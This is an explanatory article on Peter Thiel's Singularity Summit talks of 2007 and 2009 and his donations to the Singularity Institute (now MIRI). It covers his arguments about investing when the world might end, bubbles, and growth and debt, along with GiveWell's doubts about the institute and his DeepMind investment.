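# Peter Thiel's Singularity Summit talks and his funding of the Singularity Institute, 2007 to 2011

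## What was the Singularity Institute, and how much did Thiel give it?

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the online payment company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. From 2006 he was the best-known donor to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that wanted smarter-than-human machines to turn out well for people. The institute held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Thiel gave talks there in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a name it still uses.

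"The Singularity" means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can extrapolate the future from the past. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge coined the term in 1983, by analogy with the centre of a black hole, where models of physics break down. Thiel often used the word more loosely, for any radical acceleration of technology.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on July 27, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the website Timelines. Its tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean a superhuman AI designed to have good effects on people. When the institute won tax-exempt status as a charity in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its subject was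 "seed AI", meaning AI that can understand and rewrite itself, together with ways to structure an AI's goals so that it is benevolent. Combining the two is difficult because a program that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite its goals.

In its filings from 2007 on, the institute stated the wider aim of developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program that can do any intellectual task a person can) and building a research community around it. Although the institute worried about AGI, it meant to help build it, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel.

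The Singularity Institute was tiny when Thiel arrived. It ended 2004 with about $32,000 and moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Thiel was already rich and well connected. He had traded derivatives at Credit Suisse, started a small fund in California, invested in PayPal in late 1998 and run the company as it grew from four people to 900. In 2006 he was president of Clarium Capital, a hedge fund, and held an early stake in Facebook.

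### The Summits

The dates below come from Timelines, and Thiel's part mostly from the list of recorded talks on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page.

| Year | Dates | Place | Thiel's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | May 13 | Stanford University | Co-sponsor and moderator; joint introduction |
| 2007 | September 8–9 | San Francisco | Master of ceremonies; talk on financial markets and the Singularity; one panel |
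| 2008 | October 25 | San Jose | None listed |
| 2009 | October 3–4 | New York | Talk on macroeconomics and the Singularity; two panels |
| 2010 | August 14–15 | San Francisco | None listed |
| 2011 | October 15–16 | New York | Talk, "Back to the future" |
| 2012 | October 13–14 | San Francisco Bay Area | None listed, though a group of his Thiel Fellows spoke |

Accounts differ on whether Thiel co-founded the Summit. MIRI names itself, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Thiel as joint founders. But Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director from 2004 to early 2009, said in a press release that the need for wider discussion of AI "is why I have created the summit" (Emerson, 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). The release introduces Thiel at some length as PayPal's co-founder and the event's master of ceremonies, but never as a founder of the Summit.

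Neither version is impartial, since Emerson was promoting his own conference and MIRI had good reason to share credit with a famous donor. The best guide is who did what in 2006. A copy of the encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists five co-sponsors for the Stanford event: the institute, two Stanford bodies, Kurzweil's website and Thiel, who moderated before an audience of 1,300. Thiel was therefore a founding sponsor of the event and its public face, while Emerson probably organised it.

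### The gifts

Most of Thiel's support came through matching challenges, fundraising drives in which a large donor promises to match other people's gifts up to a stated limit. The donor gives only as much as other people do, so pledges and receipts need separate columns. The figures for receipts come from three sources: *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's Form 990s (the yearly financial returns that US charities file and the public can read); interview notes from February 2011 by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*.

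| Date | Pledge or role | Money recorded as received from Thiel |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 – February 2006 | Match of up to $100,000 | $100,000, if he paid the filled match in full (Timelines) |
| February 13, 2006 | Seat on the Board of Advisors | – |
| 2007 | $400,000 matching challenge; his own pledge apparently $200,000, plus a conditional $50,000 | $125,000 (*SIAI*) |
| The year to about February 2011 | – | $250,000 (Karnofsky) |
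| Late 2013 – January 2014 | Match of up to $250,000 | Limit reached |
| Lifetime, as listed in April 2026 | – | $1,627,000 (MIRI) |

The first match was about three times what the institute had in the bank a year earlier. The evidence for the 2006 payment is the institute's own account, since the analyst of its Form 990s learned of Thiel's donation that year from a conversation with staff, not from a filing.

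Accounts diverge most on the 2007 challenge. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, passing on a message from Emerson, described the whole $400,000 as "backed by" Thiel, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* called it "funded by" him. But the announcement reproduced in the Fight Aging! post thanks plural "matching fund donors". The donor it quotes, apparently Thiel, promised $200,000, with another $50,000 if the public matched half of the challenge within 45 days. The Form 990 analysis lists $125,000 from him for the year. The difference may be because other people gave less than the challenge allowed for, or because some of his money arrived in the next tax year. The analyst also warned that the list of donations was not exhaustive. Still, $125,000 is the figure to use for 2007, because the $400,000 includes other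 people's money and money that may never have come.

For 2007, the analysis lists three large donors: Thiel with $125,000, Robert Zahra with $123,000 and Brian Cartmell with $75,000. Thiel gave 39 percent of that $323,000, but his share of all donations was somewhat lower because there were also smaller gifts. Staff told Karnofsky that the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 in the year to February 2011, including $250,000 from Thiel, which is 36 to 50 percent. The lower end looks likelier, because Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, added by email that gross receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. If most of the $250,000 came in 2010, Thiel's share of that year's receipts was under 40 percent.

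No other donor seems to have given nearly as much that year, and the dependence worried even friendly observers. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the Form 990 analysis, warned that the institute would have to cut services if it lost any major donor, and said that it could not have offered its services without Thiel's initial support. But the donor base was widening. In the winter of 2010–11, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put up $125,000 for a matching challenge of their own.

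The lifetime total of $1,627,000 includes gifts made after 2011. Timelines dates the end of Thiel's funding to 2015. In late 2013 MIRI announced that Thiel would match donations one for one, and would give three dollars for every dollar from "new large donors", people who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave $5,000 or more. MIRI capped his contribution at $250,000 and reached the cap. About $83,000 from new large donors would have been enough to reach it.

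The dated sums total $475,000 for 2006, 2007 and the year to February 2011, or $725,000 with the later match. Some $900,000 of the lifetime figure therefore falls in 2008, 2009 and the remaining years up to 2015. By his last Summit talk, in October 2011, Thiel had given at least $475,000 and well short of $1.6 million, and these figures don't allow a much more precise estimate. MIRI's totals for recent donors include matching money their gifts attracted. If it counts past donors the same way, part of the $1,627,000 may not be Thiel's own money.

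These sums are small by later standards. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists the Thiel Foundation as its sixth-largest donor. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the tax filings, shows expenses of $6.51 million for 2024. Thiel's total giving would have covered about three months of that year's expenses.

### What the money paid for

The institute spent about $400,000 of its yearly budget of about $500,000 on salaries and visiting fellows. In February 2011 it had four full-time employees. According to Karnofsky's notes, their salaries were roughly $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the president, Michael Vassar, $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. Together that is $226,000, a little less than Thiel gave in the year. The visiting fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month. It gave young researchers room and board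 for a few months, and a few of them also received a stipend of $1,500 a month.

Only part of these people's work was research on AI. Some worked on decision theory and on how a self-modifying system could keep its goals fixed. Others tried to get the institute's ideas into academic venues. Yudkowsky was turning his long series of blog posts on rationality into books. Vassar wanted to set up a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on questions such as diet.

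In November 2009 the institute discovered that someone had been stealing from it. It reported theft losses of $118,803 for the year, nearly a fifth of its gross receipts.

The Summit at first cost more than it earned. *SIAI* puts the cost of the 2007 event at $101,577. Emerson's announcement of August 2007 offered tickets at $50, including two lunches and a reception. At that price, the institute would have needed more than 2,000 paying guests to cover its costs, and the earlier Stanford event had drawn 1,300. Emerson said that the low price was meant to bring people in and that tickets to such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. *SIAI* wrongly states that the conference was free until 2008, although it records the first income from the Summit in 2007.

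Income from tickets and sponsors then grew along with the costs. The Summit roughly broke even in the filings up to 2009 and made a surplus in 2010. Staff described it to Karnofsky as slightly "revenue-positive". So donors like Thiel probably subsidised the early Summits, including the first one he spoke at, and by 2010 the conference no longer needed their money.

### Why he gave

Ronald Bailey interviewed Thiel between sessions of the 2007 Summit for Reason's *Technology Is at the Center*. Thiel called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he wanted to give to worthwhile causes that no market mechanism would pay for, where the benefits are spread over all of humanity and the costs fall on a few. He had in mind work with a horizon of 20, 30 or 40 years, which is too long for a company to wait for a return. Governments and universities could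 wait, but in his view they pass over work that is too unconventional or that fits no political agenda. He thought such areas are systematically short of money, and may be the only part of philanthropy that is.

This is a standard argument about public goods, plus a claim about institutions. It explains why a neglected cause might deserve money, but not how to choose among neglected causes or tell whether a given group can do anything about its chosen problem. Thiel declined to put a probability on the Singularity. He compared it to a communist revolution as seen from the early 20th century, when nobody could have assigned a probability but people would have been wise to worry.

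In 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research against ageing. That is more than twice the lifetime total that MIRI, as the Singularity Institute is now called, credits to him.

### GiveWell's doubts

GiveWell, which advised donors on which charities did the most good, asked whether the institute could do anything about the problem it worked on. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that readers had asked about the institute several times by June 2010. GiveWell examined the question more fully in February 2011, when it interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and other staff.

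Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence and that a Friendly one would be enormously beneficial if it came first, but he doubted that this team's work would bring it about. He said that people who should understand the subject better than he did mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them, and that the many impressive speakers at the Summit rarely endorsed its mission. He also saw few cases where the institute had succeeded at something others had tried and failed to do. If the staff had rare insight into AI, he argued, they should be able to turn some of it into harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and demonstrate that insight.

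The staff conceded part of this. They were trying to publish in academic journals, and they blamed the thin record on changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had begun a new programming language, Flare, and dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem. They disagreed about products, arguing that general knowledge about building AGI could help someone finish an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky doubted that this risk outweighed the gains. He also rejected the argument that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes are astronomically high, a form of reasoning known as Pascal's Mugging. The staff said they did not rely on that argument.

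When Karnofsky said that few people endorsed the institute, the staff answered that its two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel's support, and it had not changed his mind, but he said a conversation with Tallinn might. Tallinn had spent days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. A donation alone does not show that the donor has done this kind of checking. The staff also said that a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but admitted that they had no immediate plans for using more money, which gave donors in 2011 a strong reason to give elsewhere.

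In May 2012 Karnofsky published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the charity, and a formal reply followed in July. According to Timelines, Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from November 2011, made the institute more professional and improved its standing with donors. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had bought the Summit, and in 2013 MIRI cut back public outreach in favour of mathematical research on Friendly AI. Years later Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky helped to lead, became a far larger donor than Thiel, giving $15.9 million according to MIRI's list of donors.

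### DeepMind

The most valuable thing Thiel got from the Summit was probably an introduction to Demis Hassabis. Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in August 2010, and that November they founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his lecture was "an alibi" for a minute with Thiel.

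According to one review's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the two of them to Thiel. The conference programme lists Legg and Yudkowsky on the same panel, which fits this account. Hassabis then brought up chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that he talked about how the bishop and the knight are nominally worth the same but have quite different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day.

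Thiel went on to invest about $2.25 million in DeepMind. Hodson gives the sum in pounds, as £1.4 million, or 70 percent of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. This was more than everything MIRI credits him with giving over its whole history. The investment also fits poorly with his rule from three years earlier, in 2007, that work of this kind had too long a horizon for any company.

Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, but by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson puts the return to Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000 percent, which on $2.25 million would be a gain of more than $100 million.

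## How did Thiel say investors should bet on the Singularity in 2007?

In his 2007 Summit talk, "Financial Markets and the Singularity", Thiel said investors should bet on the Singularity going well, no matter how likely they thought a bad outcome was, because nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. He used this idea to explain the stock market bubbles of the previous 25 years.

### The argument of the talk

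If possible futures follow a bell curve, most are in the middle, where life goes on much as before, and the extremes at either end (the tails) are very rare. Thiel thought the tails were "much fatter than people think", meaning that very good and very bad futures were both likelier and more extreme than most people assumed. One explanation, he told Reason magazine that weekend, was that people find it easy to imagine the climate changing, but when it comes to computers running the world "there's just no imagination at all".

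Thiel's argument was that investors should bet on a good Singularity, which would bring the biggest boom in history. A bad one would destroy the world and leave nothing to own, so someone who predicts the end of the world will "not make a lot of money" even if the prediction is right, Thiel said in a passage quoted in Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017). He expected that in a good Singularity one company or team would be "worth more than everything else put together". The best investment is that company, but an investor who can't identify it or buy into it needs a proxy whose price would rise along with it. Axios suggests San Francisco property.

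Thiel then said that if investors were making this bet without knowing where the Singularity would come from, money would rush into one candidate after another, and each would soar and then crash. Textbook theory instead predicts that markets become more efficient as information spreads, and that shares climb smoothly by perhaps 6 percent a year. Thiel said the previous 25 to 30 years looked much more like the series of booms and crashes. He listed Japan, the internet, emerging markets and Wall Street's financial engineering, and added an earlier boom in the late 1960s, when people expected whoever controlled outer space to control the future.

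Thiel wondered whether March 2000, when internet shares peaked, marked "a peak of clarity", though the usual view is that investors had lost their minds. Perhaps they saw correctly that the whole old economy was doomed over the next 20 or 30 years, and bought internet shares because these looked like the only way out. They could have been right about the old economy even though most of the companies they bought were bad investments.

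Thiel expected more booms and busts over the next ten or twenty years, until one boom turned out to be real or the world ended. (By 2009 he was forecasting that bubbles were over.) He advised investors to look for booms that other people had not yet noticed, and he guessed that the real one would be "none of the above".

### Why the chance of ruin drops out, and when it does not

An example with invented numbers, not Thiel's, shows the logic. Two shares cost $100 each, one in a technology company and one in a utility. The technology share will be worth $1,000 in a boom and $50 in a normal future. The utility share will be worth $110 in both. In a third future, ruin, both shares are worth nothing. If the world survives, the chance of a boom is one in ten.

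| Chance of ruin | Average value of the technology share | Average value of the utility share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $145 | $110 |
| 20% | $116 | $88 |
| 50% | $72.50 | $55 |

The technology share is worth about 32 percent more than the utility share in every row. If *r* is the chance of ruin, their average values are (1 − *r*) × $145 and (1 − *r*) × $110, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on *r*. A cautious investor might still prefer the utility share, because the technology share loses half its value in nine out of ten futures without ruin. But that preference doesn't depend on the chance of ruin either, since both shares are worth nothing if ruin comes.

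The chance of ruin does matter to someone deciding whether to invest at all. If that chance is 50 percent, both shares are worth less on average than the $100 they cost, so spending the money now looks better.

It also matters when someone is deciding whether to pay to prevent ruin, because that spending changes *r*. Suppose that the world's total assets will be worth $1,000 million if the world survives, and that the chance of ruin is 20 percent. Their average value is then $800 million. A programme that costs $5 million and cuts the chance of ruin to 19 percent raises the average to about $806 million, so it pays for itself even without counting the lives saved. But if an investor who owns $10 million of the total pays for the programme alone, the average value of that holding falls from $8 million to about $4 million. Each investor does best to ignore ruin and let someone else pay to prevent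 it. Thiel gave this gap in the market as his reason for donating, and he was consistent in investing as if the world would survive while giving money to improve the odds.

### "The Optimistic Thought Experiment"

Thiel developed the argument in an essay of about 10,000 words, "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", which the Hoover Institution's journal *Policy Review* published in early 2008. The good outcome is now successful globalisation, meaning falling barriers between nations, a single world market and the rise of transnational elites. The bad outcome is a "secular apocalypse", which he defined as "a world where capitalism fails". This includes human extinction, most likely through runaway technology, and wars and crises that push rich countries into fascism or anarchy. In an extract in Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization*, he described the best future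 as a narrow path between worldwide anarchy and worldwide tyranny. The path is narrow because destructive technology spreads and human nature is hard to improve.

The argument is weaker when ruin includes fascism and anarchy as well as extinction. Thiel wrote that even gold coins in a locked chest would be worthless after the apocalypse, because there would be nothing left to buy. That is true of extinction, but under fascism or anarchy, farmland, gold or a house in a quiet country might keep much of its value. Some bets on disaster could then make money, so investors could no longer ignore the chance of disaster.

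The essay gives the example of a share that will be worth $100 if civilisation succeeds, which has a one in ten chance of happening. On the usual calculation the share is worth $10. But it is worth $100 in every world where the investor survives, so Thiel asked whether it might make sense to pay any price up to that. The answer depends on what else the investor would do with the money. Cash would also be worthless after an apocalypse, so someone who would otherwise hold $50 in cash does better to buy the share at $50. Someone who would otherwise spend the money on a good holiday this year should pay no more than about $10. Real markets contain both kinds of people, so the effect could inflate prices, but not all the way to $100.

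The essay also improves on the talk's advice. Thiel argued that investors who simply forget about ruin will misjudge what a surviving world looks like. He compared them to someone who never thinks about forest fires and so undervalues the trees that can withstand most fires. For instance, if terrorists with smuggled nuclear bombs are a serious danger, the worlds that survive are disproportionately ones where somebody built good bomb detectors. An investor who thinks the danger is negligible will pay too little for a company that makes these detectors. In the table above, the odds of boom and normal among surviving futures stayed fixed as the risk of ruin rose. Thiel argued that these odds change with the risk, so the risk matters when choosing between assets.

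Other parts of the essay are closer to ordinary investment advice, and Ben Casnocha, an entrepreneur and blogger, reproduced several of them in *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment* (2008). Thiel warned that a company selling pet food online might not be a technology company, and that solutions to easy engineering problems seldom have much long-term value. He saw "eerie parallels" between Chinese shares in early 2007 and the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American stock index, in early 2000. He suggested that China's eventual winners might be private firms that investors were overlooking, as most had overlooked Google in 2000. In a book passage reproduced on Bookmate, Thiel, who owned part of Facebook and so had an interest in its success, called it perhaps the purest investment in good globalisation.

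### Were past bubbles really bets on the Singularity?

The essay traces bubbles back three centuries. According to Theopolis Institute's *Global Boom and Bust* (2018), it claims that bubbles inflate when people are excited about globalisation and burst when globalisation delivers less than promised. In 1720 the value of France's Mississippi Company approached that of France itself, although Louisiana, the expected source of its profits, had only a few thousand French inhabitants. Britain had its South Sea bubble in the same year. Before 1914 investors put their hopes in Russia, and in 1989 Japanese shares made up almost half the value of the world's stock markets. Thiel saw the recent bubbles as parts of a single "Great Boom", which would either prove justified or be "the final and greatest bubble in history".

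These examples weaken the talk's argument. If investors could produce a bubble as large as the Mississippi Company's in 1720, then large bubbles since the 1980s are poor evidence that anyone was betting on the Singularity. Under Thiel's theory, the recent busts should also be the worst in history, but it isn't clear that they are. According to the essay, British shares did not regain their 1720 level until 1815.

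One could test the claim by looking at what buyers believed and which prices rose. If buyers were betting on smarter-than-human intelligence, or at least on a radical acceleration of technology, the businesses most likely to bring it about should have risen most in price. The internet boom partly fits, since many buyers did expect a new economy to replace the old one. Japan's boom fits badly because, by Thiel's own account, people were excited about Japanese management and the idea that "Japan Inc." might run the planet. Wall Street's financial engineering fits even worse, because much of it repackaged loans on ordinary houses. Basing the theory on globalisation instead of the Singularity makes Japan and the emerging markets easier to explain, but it also makes the theory so broad that few booms could fall outside it.

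The forecast is also hard to test. Almost any new bubble would have supported it, since Thiel expected the next one to come from somewhere unexpected, though decades of calm markets alongside rapid progress in AI would have counted against it. He partly admitted this in the essay, writing that there are "no empirical means to falsify" thought experiments, as quoted in Biostasis' *Peter Thiel*.

Both halves of the theory have simpler explanations. Cheap credit and the hope of selling to someone else at a higher price can produce a bubble without any view of humanity's future. Markets may neglect disaster because fund managers have careers to protect. The law professor Saul Levmore, in *Capital Markets and Oracles* (2026), compares them to a ship's captain whose precautions against a rare disaster usually prove unnecessary and who gets blamed for arriving late. Clients judge a manager against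 other managers and often leave one who falls behind. The Star's *No one is paid to front run the apocalypse* (2017) explained the markets' mild reaction to threats of war between the United States and North Korea in the same way. A manager who sold everything to prepare for war took a large personal risk, so going along with the market was safer. The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?* likewise points out that a hedge doesn't help a manager who is fired before it pays off.

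The career explanation predicts that managers will neglect disasters the world survives, as many did in 2008, as well as those it doesn't. Thiel's argument applies only when nobody is left to pay out. His essay also offered a more ordinary explanation: the pessimists had been wrong for so long that they had lost most of their money and no longer had the capital to move prices.

### The answer to Bill Joy

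Investors can ignore the risk of ruin when they choose investments, but somebody still has to decide how to reduce it. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that people should stop developing AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they are too dangerous. When Reason asked Thiel about this at the Summit, he agreed that the technologies were dangerous but called Joy's proposal "not even wrong".

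Thiel argued that if well-meaning people stop developing these technologies, others, such as the Chinese military or terrorist groups, will develop them instead and bring about the future Joy fears. Only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban everywhere. Thiel thought that free countries were likely to develop the technologies in a more benign way, and he worried that regulation and cultural hostility were holding those countries back. He concluded that they should "hit the accelerator really hard".

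The point about enforcement is a serious objection to a ban that only some countries observe. It is a much weaker argument for acceleration, because that argument assumes that the main danger lies in who builds the technology. The institute Thiel was funding worried that even well-meaning builders might produce an AI that was not Friendly, because they did not know how to fix its goals. If the institute was right, a free country could cause the disaster itself by hurrying.

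There are other options besides relinquishment and acceleration. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), Ronald Bailey's report on the Summit for Reason, describes a proposal by James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that only governments should be allowed to own such AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey doubted that this would work, since governments are dangerous too and nobody could stop secret projects forever. He agreed with Thiel that some people would evade any restraints, but concluded that people should support the Singularity Institute's efforts to create a *friendly* AI first. Bailey's position still accepts a race to build AI, but adds a safety condition that was missing from Thiel's answer.

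Thiel's 2007 case for speed, his answer to Joy, depends on free countries staying ahead of their rivals. It would hold even if technology were advancing at record speed everywhere, so it does not rely on his later stagnation thesis, the claim that progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970. He told Reason that several technologies were "accelerating very quickly", though he also complained that government interference was slowing research on ageing.

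### Reception

The talk drew little attention at first. About 600 people attended the Summit, but Bailey's long report, published two days after it ended, doesn't mention Thiel's talk. It does cover a related talk by Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century, with no sign of acceleration. Ray Kurzweil replied that his own claims were mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't reflect how much better products have become.

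The physicist Steve Hsu watched the recordings that November. In his blog post *Singularity summit* (2007), he listed Thiel's talk among the three he had enjoyed so far, but called its investment argument "goofy". He was more interested in remarks near the end about the investor Warren Buffett's positions.

Responses to the essay were warmer but somewhat puzzled. Casnocha thought Thiel's ideas were worth following, but after reading the essay twice he still could not see the proposed connection between bubbles and globalisation, and he asked his readers for help. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called Thiel "quite a visionary". It especially liked his call for entrepreneurs and investors to return to hard and important problems, and offered nanotechnology as an example.

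Ten years after the talk, Axios recommended the video as evidence of Thiel's foresight, noting that he spoke months before the financial crash and years before investors put such high values on AI-intensive companies like Google and Facebook. He deserves some credit for anticipating the crash, since he had put Wall Street's financial engineering on his list of bubbles, though he gave no date for its end. The rise of Google and Facebook is weaker evidence, because both were already prominent internet companies in 2007 and Thiel had told his audience that the next boom would come from something they were not expecting at all.

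## Why did Thiel say in 2009 that the Singularity might come too slowly?

Thiel argued in his 2009 Summit talk, "Macroeconomics and Singularity", that rich countries had borrowed and made plans on the assumption that technology would make them much richer. If it didn't, he said, they would face repeated financial crises and perhaps lose their political freedom. He spoke in New York on October 4, about a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

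### The vote

Thiel first read out seven possible futures and asked people to raise their hands for the ones that worried them. Two writers in the hall estimated the results. Ari N. Schulman, who was live-blogging for The New Atlantis, a journal more sceptical of such futurism than most of the audience, listed five of the seven. *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Ronald Bailey's article in Reason, lists them all.

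| Feared future | Schulman's estimate | Bailey's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Robots kill everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Runaway biotechnology or biological terrorism | 30% | 30% |
| Self-copying nanomachines consume all living matter | – | 5% |
| War in the Middle East that spreads or uses new technology | 20% | 25% |
| A totalitarian state | 15% | 10% |
| Runaway global warming | – | 5% |
| The Singularity takes too long | 30% | 30% |

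These figures are rough. Bailey's add up to 110 percent, and Schulman's reach 105 percent even with two futures missing, so some people probably voted more than once. Still, both men reported biotechnology and a slow Singularity tied at the top and killer robots near the bottom, even though the charity running the conference existed because of the danger from AI.

The last option drew laughter and applause, but Notaro (2009) wrote in *Singularity Summit Coverage* that he had raised his hand for it "with all seriousness", because an explosion of intelligence could solve most of the world's problems. Thiel also took it seriously, saying that a slow Singularity was perhaps the most dangerous of the seven and that people rarely talked about it.

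### The argument

Several people who heard the talk summarised it, including the science blogger Razib Khan. Put together, their accounts give an argument with six steps:

1. Economic forecasts for rich countries assume that new technology will keep raising what each worker produces.
2. Technology has delivered less than people expected. American real wages (wages adjusted for rising prices) have been flat since 1973, and Americans work more hours than they did then.
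3. All credit is a claim on the future. People can borrow more than they could repay today because they and their lenders expect them to be richer later.
4. The crisis of 2008 came about because those expectations were too high.
5. People and governments have already made commitments that only growth can pay for, so stability depends on growth.
6. Developed countries cannot grow fast enough without rapid technological progress, so stability depends on a good Singularity.

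For the second step, Thiel recalled that several decades earlier people had expected Americans to end up rich and bored. According to Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, he also told the audience to look at 1950s science fiction and notice how little the world had changed since. On the fourth step, Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that Thiel called the slump a technology crisis, not a housing one. Thiel concluded that the good Singularity was "the most important social, political, economic, and technological issue confronting us".

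Some invented numbers, not Thiel's, show how disappointing growth can turn reasonable promises into a heavy burden. A country earns $100 billion a year and pays $20 billion of it to creditors and pensioners, leaving $80 billion for everyone else. It expects to grow by 3 percent a year, which would multiply its income by 2.43 in 30 years. It therefore promises to pay $48.5 billion in that year, still a fifth of its expected income. All sums are adjusted for inflation.

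| Actual growth per year | Income after 30 years | Share that the promises take | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $243 billion | 20% | $194 billion |
| 2% | $181 billion | 27% | $133 billion |
| 1% | $135 billion | 36% | $86 billion |

With growth of 1 percent a year, income multiplies by only 1.35 over 30 years. Nearly all of the gain goes to creditors and pensioners. Everyone else has hardly more than before, and they will probably vote to break some of the promises made to those two groups. Thiel was right that a country can get into this kind of trouble without its economy ever shrinking.

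### Had progress stalled since 1973?

A reader disputed Thiel's figures in a comment under Schulman's post, saying that he had counted wages but not benefits such as health insurance. The reader said that with benefits included, pay had risen dramatically since 1973, and that total employment costs per employee had gone up by 17 percent in the past four years alone. That is about 4 percent a year, but the reader did not mention inflation. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, the real gain was only about 1 percent a year.

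Both men had a point. The typical American's hourly wage, after inflation, was not much higher in 2009 than in 1973. Average pay including benefits rose considerably more, because benefits grew and high earners' pay rose much faster than everyone else's. Khan remembered Thiel talking about "median" wages, the pay of the worker in the middle, and that version of the claim is roughly right.

But flat median wages are weak evidence about technology, because they also depend on how a country divides its income. American output per hour rose much faster than the median wage over the same period. Thiel could have made a better case from output per hour, which grew more slowly in the two decades after 1973 than in the two before. It did keep growing, though, and a listener who heard only the wage figure might have concluded that progress had stopped.

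The claim about working hours is weaker. According to the same reader, the average worker put in 1,888 hours in 1973 and 1,792 in 2008, a fall of more than two working weeks. Thiel may have been thinking of households, many of which worked more hours in total because more women had taken paid jobs.

Thiel had not settled on the view that technology had stalled. Three months later he told Wired, in a passage that Biostasis quotes, that people had been living through "a unique period of accelerating technological progress", and warned that it might not continue. If progress had been accelerating, disappointing technology can't have caused the crisis. But he could still fear a future slowdown, because debts taken on in the expectation of growth are dangerous whenever growth falls short.

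### Did disappointing technology cause the crisis?

Thiel told the audience that a world where everything grows every year won't have a credit crisis. But lenders can expect too much even from a technology that works. The American panic of 1873 followed a boom in railways, which were as transformative as any technology of the century, because investors had built more lines than could cover their costs.

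The timing is also hard to explain, because if wages had been flat since 1973, lenders had 35 years to notice. Thiel partly answered this in an interview that Econlib (2011) quotes, saying that people in 1995 had "tremendous expectations" of how much wealthier the country would be by 2010. On this account, the internet boom raised people's hopes, they borrowed against the wealth they expected, and the bust came when it failed to arrive.

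Econlib's readers were not convinced. One suggested that Thiel might have cause and effect partly reversed, since venture capital funds with too much money to spend would naturally talk up new technologies. The same reader thought that if investors had forecast technology better, the money would have gone into property instead. Another pointed out that the economist Joseph Schumpeter had held the opposite theory, that bursts of innovation drive booms and that slumps follow as the economy adjusts.

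The objection about property is the most damaging. Many of the worst loans of the 2000s went to people who could repay only if their house rose in price and they then sold it or borrowed more against it. Their lenders were betting on house prices, a bet they could have made without any view about technology. Slow growth probably made the debts harder to repay afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the losses were concentrated in mortgages.

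### Does stability need a Singularity?

Schulman compared the argument to a poker player saying that a pair of threes should beat a flush because he has already promised his winnings to his landlord. The comparison is unfair because Thiel worried that growth might not come. He didn't say that it must come because people need it. But he gave no reason to think that the growth he wanted was achievable, and people's need for it isn't evidence that it was.

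Thiel also asked for far more than his argument requires. In the example above, 3 percent growth is enough to pay every promise in full, and 2 percent still leaves everyone else much better off than before. Rich countries have grown at such rates for long periods without smarter-than-human intelligence. The argument therefore supports better research and more productive industries, but it supports the Singularity only in Thiel's loose sense of the word, or if ordinary innovation is nearly exhausted, which he did not show.

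Countries that can't grow out of their debts have other options. Default moves a loss from the borrower to the lender, but the factories and skills remain. Inflation reduces the real value of fixed debts, though it does little about pensions that rise with prices. People can also save more or retire later. According to Reason, Thiel warned that without fast growth Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80.

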